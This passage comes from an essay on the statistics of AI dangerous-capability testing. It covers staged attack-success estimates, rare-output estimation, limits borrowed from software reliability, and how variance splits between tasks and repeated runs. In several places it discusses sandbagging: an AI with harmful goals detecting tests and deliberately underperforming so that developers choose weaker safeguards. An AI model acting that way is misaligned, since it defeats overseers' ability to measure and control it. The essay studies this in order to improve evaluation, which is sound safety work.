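p = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 after 1) × P(stage 3 after 2) × P(stage 4 after 3)

Suppose the tester runs each of the four stages ten times, starting from a point where the earlier stages are complete, and the system passes each stage in 3 of the 10 runs. The estimated success rate for the whole task is 0.3^4 = 0.81%, from 40 runs that each cover a quarter of the task. A tester who ran the whole task would need 369 runs for a 95% chance of seeing even one success. The estimate is still rough, since ten runs per stage leave a 95% interval of very approximately 0.1% to 5%.

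The same idea would give the twenty invented runs some of the evidence they lack about the last steps. Five of them, or 25%, reached step 16. Suppose that the tester had saved the state of the network and the system's notes at that step, then started 20 new runs from the five saved states, and 4 of these reached step 24. Suppose also that 20 further runs from those four states produced 6 completed attacks. The estimate would be 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 1.5%, with an approximate 95% upper limit of 4.6%. (The true uncertainty is larger, because all the later runs descend from the same five.)

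The staged estimate is close to the 1.2% and 1.9% from the fitted curves, but it uses runs that attempted the last steps. If only 1 of the last 20 runs had finished, the staged estimate would have fallen to 0.25%, while the curves would have stayed the same.

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind brought this milestone method to dangerous-capability testing in 2024, starting each stage from a human-written solution to the earlier stages. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024), Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues proved that, if a task requires every stage in order, the method's estimate from n runs per stage never has a higher variance than an estimate from n complete runs. They then tested the method on ten tasks that GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo could solve often enough for 100 complete runs to measure the true success rate.

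When Højmark and colleagues counted a complete run as a success only if it passed every milestone in the set order, the true success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% confidence interval for one of the ten tasks. When they counted any run with the correct final answer, the true rate fell outside the interval for seven tasks, and the method consistently underestimated it because the systems had found other ways to reach the answer. This is the same error as in the example of the copy that never tries the unpatched server, and it occurred even though the researchers had chosen tasks with a strict sequence of steps. A network attack probably offers more alternative routes than these tasks did.

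Phuong and colleagues used a second method for tasks that a system could not complete even in stages. An expert went through the system's possible next actions, from most to least probable, and chose the first that would make progress. Choosing the i-th action multiplied the estimated probability of success by 1/(i(i + 1)). This amounts to importance sampling with the wrong weight. If the expert always accepted the first action, the system would need no help, but each step would still halve the estimate, leaving about 0.1% after ten steps. Højmark and colleagues found that these estimates were consistently too low and had little relation to the true success rates.

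### When stage results certify the whole task

If a system fails every run at every stage, the product of the observed rates is zero, which is no more useful than zero successes in twenty complete runs. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) derives the upper bound that such a result supports. In one of its examples, taken from tests by Phuong and colleagues, two Gemini 1.0 models each failed all ten runs at each of the four stages of a task.

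If all forty failures had been on the complete task, the 97.5% upper bound on p would be 8.8%. Forty failures spread over four stages can give a much lower bound. Among the stage probabilities that would produce forty failures at least 2.5% of the time, the product is highest when all four are 8.8%. The bound on one complete run is therefore 0.088^4, or about one in 16,600.

How this bound grows over many attempts depends on what the attacker loses after a failure. Let every stage have the same small success probability s, and let B be the number of attempts, counting each try at a single stage as one. For a task with k stages, the chance of finishing is approximately

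B × s^k if every failure sends the attacker back to the start

(B × s)^k / k! if the attacker keeps every stage already passed

With four stages, ten times as many attempts raise the risk about tenfold if a failure erases all progress and 10,000-fold if the attacker keeps it. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used the forty failures to calculate how many attempts could be made before the risk of a completed task exceeds 1%. They found a limit of 169 attempts if a failure erases all progress (185 by a more exact computer calculation), but only 10 if the attacker keeps it.

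The amount of testing needed differs even more. To show that the risk over a million attempts is at most one in 10,000, the tester needs about 1,200 failures if progress is lost after a failed attempt and about 16 million if it is kept. An intruder can usually keep using a stolen password after failing at the next step, so real network attacks seem closer to the case where progress is kept. If so, testing a few prepared stages would give very little assurance that the risk is low.

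These bounds also require that the attacker cannot bypass the stages, and that the chance of passing a stage in real use never exceeds the chance in the test, whatever happened earlier in the attack. Suppose one prompt in ten lets the system pass every stage and the other nine make it fail every stage. If each test run uses a fresh prompt, the system passes each stage 10% of the time, so multiplying the rates for two stages gives 1%. But an attacker who uses the same prompt for both stages completes them 10% of the time. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues acknowledge that the stage tests do not check this condition, and cite Højmark and colleagues' low estimates as one reason to doubt it.

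### Estimating rare outputs without finding them

Importance sampling and splitting work only if the tester can find some successes. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues for estimating the probability of catastrophic outputs even when nobody can find an input that causes one. One reason is that the space of possible inputs is too large to search thoroughly. Another is that an AI system with harmful goals might behave well whenever it detected signs of a test. Such a system would occasionally mistake a test for real use, so its probability of catastrophe during testing might be tiny but still much higher than a harmless system's.

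The proposed method tracks a distribution of inputs through the network instead of running inputs one at a time. A neural network turns its input into a long list of numbers, called activations, and transforms the list layer by layer. The researchers describe the possible inputs with a simple distribution, such as a many-dimensional normal distribution, and approximate how each layer changes it. They then use the distribution at the last layer to estimate the probability of a catastrophic output.

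In an illustration from the Alignment Research Center, an output is catastrophic only if 20 internal quantities are all too large at once. If each is too large once in a hundred inputs, and they vary independently, the probability is (1/100)^20, or 10^−40. No feasible amount of sampling could reveal an event that rare. But if a single cause drives all 20 quantities, the probability could be as high as one in a hundred. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on finding such causes. The center said that, in its experiments, its methods had not yet outperformed those based on importance sampling.

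Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, ran that comparison at the Alignment Research Center on three very small language models. They estimated how often, on random inputs, a model would rank a particular token as the most probable next one. To know the true answers, they ran about 4.3 billion inputs through each model for each of eight kinds of input. They tested the methods on tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

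Two of the methods used importance sampling to search for inputs that produced the token. A third split each sampled activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombined parts from different samples as if they were independent, which turned 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. A fourth fitted a normal curve. Both importance-sampling methods were more accurate than recombination, and the normal curve was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token.

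Wu and Hilton still expect importance sampling to fail on some systems. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function whose output looks random. It isn't feasible to search for an input that gives a chosen output, but we can estimate the probability of that output by treating the function as random, which makes all outputs about equally likely.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) showed that the ranking depends on the measure of error. For the rarest tokens, the importance-sampling methods often found no suitable input and returned an estimate of exactly zero. Wu and Hilton's measure is undefined at zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a real tester would not have. Parulekar and Liu used a measure that can handle zeros and lets the user choose how much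 more to penalize an underestimate than an overestimate.

They also introduced a method that applies splitting to activations. It keeps the samples closest to producing the token, discards the rest, makes slightly changed copies of those it kept, and repeats this at higher and higher levels. It avoided most of the zeros. It generally did better than recombination when overestimates and underestimates were about equally bad. Recombination did better when underestimates were much worse, because its estimates tended to be too high.

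A method that errs upward has some appeal in safety testing, but recombination overestimated most for the rarest tokens, so a developer could not correct its estimates by dividing them all by a fixed number. An estimate of zero is worse, because the tester cannot tell whether the event is practically impossible or the search failed. None of these experiments involved anything like a 32-step attack, but they suggest that a method's average accuracy on events common enough to check is a poor guide to how it will err on rarer ones.

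### Measuring a copy trained for the worst case

The tester needs no correction when a user could make the same change to the system. This is the case with open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. A test of the published version can underestimate the worst case, because a determined user could remove the model's tendency to refuse and improve its skill in a dangerous field.

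Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained copies of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, then measured their capabilities (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The researchers had in mind a skilled and well-funded attacker who could train an existing model further but could not build one like it from scratch.

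They compared the copies with other developers' open-weight models and with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its "High" danger threshold in both fields. The copies did worse than o3 overall on OpenAI's own tests. In outside biology tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, gpt-oss performed about as well as o3. Compared with the other open-weight models, gpt-oss added at most a little capability in biology. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

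The comparison with o3 supports the release only if OpenAI was right to place o3 below the threshold. The comparison with other open-weight models tends to overstate the risk added by the release, because Wallace and colleagues did not give those models the same training and so underestimated what an attacker could already do with them. The measured capability of the copies is also a lower bound on what further training can achieve. An attacker who later finds a better training method can apply it to the same published weights, which OpenAI cannot recall.

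## The case that testing cannot set an upper limit

Some researchers think that every capability test, including OpenAI's test of its specially trained gpt-oss copies, gives only a lower bound on what a system can do. They argue that a test can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe, however carefully a statistician analyses the results.

There are two separate arguments for this view. The first is that the acceptable rate of disaster may be so low that nobody could run enough tests to confirm that a system meets it. The second is that a system may fail a test because of the tester's methods rather than its own limits, in which case more runs would not help.

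### Rates too low to test

The arithmetical argument comes from engineers who assess software for aircraft and nuclear plants. The rare event is a software failure in their work and a successful attack in a capability test, but the statistics are the same. A common requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion operating hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider this reasonable, since even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

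In the same year, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli published *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, which considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours, so a single copy would run for 1.1 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

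A tester could instead rely on a long period without failures. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much such a period is worth. Suppose that software fails at a constant but unknown rate, and that the tester begins by treating every rate as equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of a further t hours without one is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A thousand clean hours therefore give only even odds of another thousand, and even odds of a billion clean hours would require a billion clean hours of testing. Any system that typically runs for about t₀ hours or longer before failing could easily have a clean record of t₀ hours, so we can't tell from that record whether the system is about to fail or would last for centuries.

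After all twenty invented runs failed, the equivalent formula for separate attempts gives a 51% chance that the next twenty would all fail too, and a 2% chance that the next thousand would. These figures depend heavily on the starting assumption, and with the Jeffreys prior the 51% becomes 71%.

A tester with good reasons to trust the software can start from a more favourable prior, but then the test adds very little. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, engineers who want a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand essentially have to believe the software meets that target before they begin.

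Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the limit. The first is to extrapolate from how much software improves as programmers fix its bugs. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the airliner standard, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

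The second is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million executions, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that defeats one version is likely to defeat another. No feasible test could establish independence at the required level, because the simultaneous failures are too rare to observe. Multiplying success rates across the stages of a cyberattack carries a similar risk, because the product can be tiny but depends on an assumption of independence that the stage tests don't check.

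The best-known version of the argument concerns self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock (2016), starts from the US fatality rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-success formula, autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet.

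In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones (2025) calls the 400-year figure "just silly" because it assumes only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, the same distance would take 14 years. The robotaxi company Waymo reports more than 270 million autonomous miles through June 2026. That is close to Kalra and Paddock's first figure, but their calculation would apply only if nobody had died during those miles and the software and driving conditions had stayed much the same. Waymo also drove these miles in service, whereas Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer could demonstrate before release.

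### How low the rate has to be

Kalra and Paddock concluded, however, that test driving can be sufficient for more common events. Human drivers in the United States have 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without a reported injury or crash would be enough to show that autonomous cars do no worse on either measure.

Butler and Finelli recognise another exception, for systems that act rarely and can be tested quickly, though they think few real-time systems qualify. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the airliner standard takes 16 days. If the system handles ten inputs a second, the same testing takes more than a million years.

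In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say that the limit of testing depends on the claim, the confidence required and the evidence available about the particular system. They deny having set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, though later readers often credited them with one. Faster computers had already made much longer simulated tests possible, so the main doubt could shift to whether the test equipment was recording failures correctly.

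Many capability thresholds concern success rates of a percent or more, which testers can measure. A system that completes a network attack in 1% of its runs is a serious threat if each run costs $168. Ruling out that rate would take 299 runs without a success, at a cost of about $50,000.

How low the rate must be depends on the number of attempts an attacker can make. Suppose a developer wants 95% confidence that an attacker with N attempts has at most a 5% chance of succeeding even once. The highest acceptable p satisfies (1 − p)^N = 0.95, and the n clean runs must satisfy (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Dividing the logarithms gives

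n/N = ln 0.05/ln 0.95 ≈ 58

| Attacker's attempts | Clean runs needed | Cost at $168 a run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 585 | $98,000 |
| 1,000 | about 58,400 | $9.8 million |
| 1,000,000 | about 58.4 million | $9.8 billion |

A developer has the resources to run the first test and perhaps the second. The arithmetical argument is therefore weak for a small group with a limited budget but strong for a model that many people can use, where all attackers' attempts count together. Kaur's evidential ceiling leads to much the same division between common harms and rare ones.

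### What a failed run leaves open

The argument about what a failed test means would hold even if evaluators could run unlimited tests. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024), writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, argue that a success proves a capability but a failure does not disprove one, because better prompts, tools or further training might have produced a success. They say there are "no principled methods to tell whether capabilities are being optimally elicited".

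Their main example is CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, one type of vulnerability. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and manages its work. With this scaffolding, the model exploited 71% with one attempt at each and 100% with several.

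None of the methods for analysing scattered results would have predicted the rise to 71%. If a tester had seen 5 successes in 100 attempts with the original set-up, the 95% upper bound on p would have been about 10%. With 10,000 attempts and the same success rate, the bound would have been closer to 5%, and so even further from 71%. A fitted tail or a scatter factor would have had the same problem, because runs with the old scaffolding contained no information about what the new scaffolding would add.

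GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and Barnett and Thiergart thought later models might need less help of this kind because developers would train them to act as agents. McFadyen and colleagues measured gains in 2026 that suggest large gaps remain on some tests and have nearly vanished on others. Those gains came from changing simple settings, such as the token limit, so they are lower bounds on what a skilled user might add. Better tools, for example, could still raise a score after more tokens have stopped helping.

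Barnett and Thiergart also warn against taking comfort from partial failures. A language model can learn a skill from information it receives during a task, without further training. A system that narrowly fails every component of an attack might therefore learn what it lacks while carrying one out. Evaluators also test only the dangers they have thought of.

A more troubling possibility is that a system underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a system with harmful goals might recognise a test of its hacking ability and deliberately do badly. Its developer could then adopt security measures too weak for the system's real abilities. In this case p would be higher in use than in testing, and the upper bound calculated from zero successes would hold only for testing.

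Barnett and Thiergart say this could happen but do not estimate how likely it is. One proposed remedy is to train the system further on the tested task so that its full ability shows. They accept that this might work where people can supply examples of success, such as known software vulnerabilities. It would not work for attacks no human has discovered, because there would be no examples to train on.

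### Bounds for a stated attacker

These objections show that any upper bound is conditional on the elicitation behind it, but not that a conditional bound is useless. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the reliability of ordinary software always depends on its environment, so the same program can be dependable for one user and not for another. Likewise, an evaluator can claim that p is below 1% for people with a specified set of tools, token budget and level of skill. A developer can then compare those people with the attackers it is worried about.

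Barnett and Thiergart accept that testing could in principle set an upper limit for human misuse, where the only capabilities that matter are those that people can draw out. It could work if the evaluators were better than the attackers at finding dangerous uses. Evaluators may have advantages such as access to versions without safety training and permission to train the model further, but they would lose these if attackers obtained the model's weights. Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but might not match a state, whose abilities are largely secret. They also consider it extremely likely that current evaluations overlook important threats or fail to draw out the model's full ability.

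A usable bound would therefore state a budget and a level of skill. For example, an evaluator might report that experienced security testers, using a version without safeguards and 10 million tokens per run, made 585 attempts without a success. That result would support the claim in the table for attackers of equal or lesser skill who have ten attempts. It would not cover attackers with better scaffolding unless the evaluator added a margin for the elicitation gap. The claim would also need a date, because attackers' methods improve. A developer that runs the model only on its own computers can repeat the test when a new method appears and withdraw access if necessary.

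A bound that assumes an attacker with a stated budget and skill is much less useful for a system that might cause harm on its own initiative. Such a system needs no outside attacker, and it might use abilities that no evaluator had managed to draw out. Barnett and Thiergart's argument is strongest for these systems, and I don't see how a statistical analysis of test results alone could answer it.

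### Adding modest prior evidence

Evaluators usually know something about a system before they test it. A standard Bayesian analysis can use that knowledge, but it requires a complete prior, meaning that evaluators must specify how likely each possible value of p is. Hardly anyone can justify that much detail.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed a version of conservative Bayesian inference for self-driving cars that avoids this problem. The assessor makes only a limited statement, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below some target. Many priors are consistent with that statement, and the method reports the least favourable conclusion that any of them gives.

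Applied to a capability test, let θ be the evaluator's prior confidence that p is no higher than a target ε, and let L be the higher limit that the evaluator wants to claim. After n runs without a success, the lowest possible confidence that p is within L is

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − L)^n]

In this worst case, p equals ε with probability θ and otherwise lies just above L. The good systems then have the highest p that the prior statement allows, and the bad ones barely exceed L, which makes the two groups hard to tell apart.

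Suppose the evaluator was 80% confident before the twenty invented runs that p was at most 1%. After twenty failures, they can be at least 96% confident that p is at most 10%. The zero-success bound, which doesn't use this prior, was 13.9%. The two kinds of confidence differ in meaning, since the Bayesian figure is a probability about this particular system. A claim that p is at most 1% needs more runs. The next table uses a target ε of 0.1%.

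| Prior confidence that p is at most 0.1% | Clean runs for 95% confidence that p is at most 1% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 569 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 80% | 173 |
| 90% | 83 |

Conservative Bayesian inference needs far fewer than the usual 299 runs only when the evaluator was already fairly confident. It also reacts strongly to a single success. One success in 473 runs still supports the 1% claim by the ordinary confidence bound, but with 80% prior confidence and an assumption that p is at least one in a million, the confidence that conservative Bayesian inference guarantees falls to about 4%. This is because the least favourable prior then places the systems that meet the claim at one in a million, where even one success would be very surprising.

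For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior confidence on simulations, checks on simple safety subsystems and the records of similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for such records. If n similar products all met a requirement, and nothing else is known, the next one will meet it with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), so nine successes would give 91%. But developers build each new AI model to be more capable than the last, so earlier models are poor evidence that the next one is safe, as the results on Zero Energy showed. The new model's own failures on much easier tasks would be better evidence, provided it was not underperforming on purpose.

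Later work has extended the method and found further risks in using it. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst-case probabilities that software will run without failure in future, which is closer to what a developer needs to know about an attacker with a fixed number of attempts. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that records without enough detail can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an assessor tries to be cautious. Its example is a car's safety monitor whose log counts failures without separating false alarms from missed dangers.

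They also describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues for releasing a vehicle in stages, so that each period of safe operation supports a claim about the next. This fits Littlewood and Strigini's formula, under which a system that has run safely for a given period has only an even chance of running safely for another period of that length, but a 91% chance for one a tenth as long. Staged release of an AI model would provide similar evidence only if the developer noticed successful attacks, and even the first might do serious harm.

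### Standards that no system can meet

If no clean result could count in a system's favour, the weakest model would need the same safeguards as the strongest, and developers would gain nothing by testing thoroughly. Littlewood and Strigini report a similar complaint from engineering, that requirements too strict to verify serve "more to pave the way for future litigation than to safeguard current users". They reply that such a requirement usually comes from a risk analysis of the whole aircraft or plant, so unless engineers can show that the software meets it, they cannot show that the aircraft or plant is safe enough.

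Butler and Finelli saw only two options, relaxing the requirement or giving up on proving it by experiment, and liked neither. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues against taking the second option in every case, because engineers can quantify software reliability in at least some cases and may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard in those cases.

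Barnett and Thiergart say that evaluations can still show the latest point at which a developer must act, so a dangerous result can trigger restrictions, but a clean one cannot justify removing them. This rule protects well against false reassurance but provides no way to correct a false alarm.

Littlewood and Strigini describe British nuclear guidelines that required plant designers to assume safety-critical software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed, and to add separate protection where that failure rate was too high. An AI developer could similarly plan for the highest success rate that its tests have not ruled out. If that rate is 1% per attempt, an attacker whom the developer stops after ten attempts has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once.

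## How much of the scatter is chance

Confidence bounds, fitted tails and scatter factors all treat the twenty runs as independent draws from one distribution. That is reasonable if the runs differ only by chance, in which case a tester can learn about the rare best runs by repeating the test. But some scatter comes from differences between tasks, prompts or tools. Repeating a prompt that doesn't work will never show that another prompt does. The more of the scatter comes from such differences, the stronger the case that a series of failures mostly reflects the tester's methods.

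The two are not always easy to tell apart. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists ambiguous task wording, tool errors, slow services, and rules for retries and timeouts among the causes of variation between repeats. A tool error may affect only some runs, but a badly worded task affects all of them. The misconfigured router on the Zero Energy range presumably helped the models in every attempt, so more attempts could not have averaged out its effect.

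### Splitting the variance

Variance is the average squared distance of results from their mean. If the causes of scatter act independently, their variances add up:

total variance = between-task + between-configuration + run-to-run

A configuration, or set-up, is one combination of prompt, tools and settings. Suppose a tester chooses T tasks, tries C configurations on each, makes m runs of each configuration and averages everything. The variance of that average is

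V_task/T + V_config/(T × C) + V_run/(T × C × m)

Repeating runs reduces only the variance due to chance. Suppose tasks account for 40% of a single run's variance, configurations for 20% and chance for 40%. With four tasks, one configuration per task and five runs of each, the variance of the average is 10 + 5 + 2 = 17% of a single run's. Doubling the repeats lowers this to 16%, while doubling the tasks lowers it to 8.5%.

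For results that are either success or failure, a task with success probability p has a run-to-run variance of p(1 − p), and the between-task variance is the variance of p itself. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive the variance of the average for M tasks with N runs each:

(variance of p)/M + (average of p(1 − p))/(N × M)

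In a simulation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, with each task's p drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the correct standard error of the average is 0.073. A tester who treats the 400 runs as 400 independent tasks gets 0.025, about a third of that, and the underestimate gets worse with more runs per task.

### Twenty runs from four set-ups

The usual measure of this problem is the intraclass correlation r, the share of the total variance that lies between groups. It is zero if runs of the same set-up are no more alike than runs of different ones, and one if a set-up always gives the same result. For estimating an average, n runs in groups of m are worth only

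n/(1 + (m − 1)r)

independent runs. Suppose the twenty invented runs were four set-ups of five repeats, with r = 0.5. They would count as 20/3, or about 6.7 runs, and the upper bound for zero successes would rise from 13.9% to about 36%.

The 36% is an approximation, because the formula describes averages and the bound also depends on how p varies. If some set-ups never succeed and the rest succeed about two-thirds of the time, the bound is 36%. If p follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, the bound is about 29%.

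Repeating the same set-ups more times hardly helps. However many runs a set-up gets, it counts as at most 1/r independent runs, which is two here. Four set-ups therefore count as at most eight runs, and the approximate bound stays above 31%. Twenty set-ups with one run each would bring it back to 13.9%. If all twenty runs used one prompt, they would count as only 1.9 runs towards a claim about other prompts, and the bound would be 79%.

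The right bound depends on which set-ups the claim is about.

| Quantity bounded after twenty failures in four set-ups | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| Average p of the four set-ups tested | 13.9% |
| Average p of all set-ups of the same kind, if r = 0.5 | about 36% |
| p of the best of the four set-ups tested | 45% |

The 13.9% holds for the four tested set-ups even if their success probabilities differ, because unequal probabilities make twenty straight failures less likely than equal ones with the same average. The 45% is high because the best set-up had only five runs. The 45% is the relevant figure for an attacker who knows which set-up works best and will therefore keep using it.

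Grouping also changes the estimates from graded scores. The exponential tail gave a 1.2% chance of completing all 32 steps, because a quarter of the runs passed step 14 and about 5% of those would be expected to finish. Suppose all five runs that passed step 14 came from the same set-up. An attacker who always used that set-up would finish about 5% of runs and would have a 64% chance of completing at least one attack in twenty attempts, compared with 22% at the 1.2% rate. The twenty scores are the same in both cases, so the tester has to record which set-up produced each one.

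### The same average with unequal p

The spread of p also determines how much an attacker gains by retrying. Suppose every task in a large collection has p = 0.01. A hundred attempts at any one of them would produce at least one success 63% of the time. Now suppose one task in 100 has p = 1 and the rest have p = 0. The average is still 1%, but a hundred attempts at a randomly chosen task would produce at least one success only 1% of the time, the same as a single attempt.

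The second case is less reassuring if the groups are prompts, because an attacker can switch between prompts more easily than between targets. Someone who picks a prompt at random for each of 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success in both cases. But in the second case, an attacker who finds the prompt that works can reuse it and succeed every time. A tester also has reason to vary the prompts, because 100 runs of one randomly chosen prompt would probably miss the danger.

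Most collections of tasks will be somewhere between these extremes. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give a formula for the chance of at least one success in k attempts if p follows a beta distribution with parameters α and β:

pass@k = 1 − the product of (β + j)/(α + β + j) for j = 0 to k − 1

The average p is α/(α + β), and r is 1/(α + β + 1). With an average of 1% and r = 0.5, a hundred attempts at one task succeed at least once only about 5% of the time. Zhou and colleagues checked the formula on coding problems by fitting it to half of them and predicting pass@3 on the other half. A single prediction was off by 6.4 percentage points on average, but the errors mostly cancelled over 50 random splits, leaving a bias of about 1 point. That is encouraging for three attempts at problems models often solve, but little evidence about a hundred attempts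 at something they almost never do.

A system's average success rate can also change without much change in what it can achieve over repeated attempts. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after further training on about 500 business tasks. Training raised the average success rate by 4 to 15 points in each of five business areas. But with 20 attempts per task, the two versions solved nearly the same share of tasks at least once. Training had mostly made the model more reliable at tasks it could already sometimes do. For a dangerous capability, greater reliability matters much less to an attacker who can make twenty attempts than to one who can make only one.

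### Measurements from repeated runs

Bjarnason and colleagues used their 60,000 coding runs to work out how many repeats a comparison between systems needs. Across their twelve combinations of model, scaffold and temperature, the score from one pass over the 500 problems typically had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With that much noise, they calculate that an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gain at the usual 5% significance level requires about 9 passes (4,500 runs) per system, and the same chance of detecting a 1-point gain requires 36 passes (18,000 runs).

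Changing the scaffold had a much larger effect than chance. The model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the problems with one scaffold and 34.9% with the other. More runs with the weaker scaffold would not have revealed this gap, as with GPT-4 Turbo before Naptime.

The results also allow a rough estimate of r. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the problems on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between passes. If the results on different problems vary independently, the average p(1 − p) is 500 × 0.015², or 0.11. The total variance is 0.344 × 0.656, or 0.23. The average p(1 − p) is about half of that, so r is about 0.5. The beta formula gives an r of about 0.6 from the model's pass@5 of 52.9%.

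Zhou and colleagues estimated r directly. They gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems from the practice site LeetCode, with two prompts and five runs per prompt. The median model's r was 0.74, and on average a model solved all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. For a claim about new problems, a typical model's 495 runs with one prompt are therefore equivalent to only about 125 independent runs, and an interval that treats all 495 as independent is about half as wide as it should be. For a claim about these 99 problems alone, the same interval is about twice as wide as it needs to be.

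For the median model, running each problem an unlimited number of times instead of once would narrow the interval for new problems by only 14%. Zhou and colleagues caution that they tested one benchmark at a temperature of 0.3, and that repeats would help more if sampling were more random or a larger share of the problems were of medium difficulty. The models also wrote each program in one response, so early differences could not grow over hundreds of actions.

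Longer tasks show more variation from run to run. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents four tasks in astronomy and genomics that called for finding and operating a specialist scientific model. They varied the information given, the reasoning format, the instructions to check answers, the time limit and the size of the underlying model, and ran each of the 432 resulting configurations five times on every task. On the three tasks where using the specialist model was the right choice, about 54% of the variance in scores came from repeating the same configuration, and the other 46% from changing it.

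That 54% leaves out differences between tasks and counts only runs that scored clearly above a trivial answer. Including every completed run raises it to about 61%. Both figures exclude runs that hit the time limit, which have no score but made up 19% of all runs across the four tasks. A capability test would count those runs as failures, so neither percentage applies directly to an attack that a system might not finish.

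The amount of apparent chance also depended on what the agents knew. In one task, they had to use images to estimate how far away galaxies were. When the agents received only the task description, about nine in ten completed runs failed to beat a trivial answer by a clear margin. With a full recipe, every completed run matched the specialist model's score. Success without the recipe could have been mistaken for rare luck, although anyone who supplied the missing information would have succeeded every time. An attacker with expert knowledge could likewise succeed routinely at a task where test runs rarely do.

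Chance accounted for even more of the variance in the flight-delay experiment by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka. Among runs that followed the rules, the standard deviation within a typical pairing of agent and model was 0.0107, while the averages of the six pairings differed by at most 0.0095. In a comparison of two agents on the same model with three runs each, the weaker agent would have come out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. In tests of voice agents, *EVA-Bench* (2026) also found more variance between repeated trials than between scenarios on all nine of its measures.

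| Test | Groups compared | Share of variance from run to run |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, short programs | Problems | 26% for the median model |
| Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview | Problems | roughly 40% to 50% |
| Wiedmann and colleagues, scientific tasks | Configurations within a task | 54% |
| Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, flight delays | Pairings of agent and model | over 90% |

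The figures for DeepSWE-preview and the flight-delay experiment are calculated from the published averages and standard deviations. The percentages rise down the table partly because the groups become more alike. Coding problems range from trivial to impossible, while the six pairings all worked on the same problem and performed similarly. An evaluator therefore cannot take the share due to chance from one test and use it in another, although an engineer can do this with the scatter of an aluminium alloy.

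### Dividing a fixed budget

For estimating an average, Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of repeats from r and the relative costs:

√[((1 − r)/r) × (cost of a new problem/cost of a run)]

If r = 0.5 and a new problem costs as much as ten runs, the best number is about three. Milletarì and Kundu leave the division of a testing budget to future work, and neither paper considers a tester who cares only about rare successes. For that purpose, the useful quantity is the chance of seeing at least one success. With G randomly chosen set-ups and m runs of each, it is

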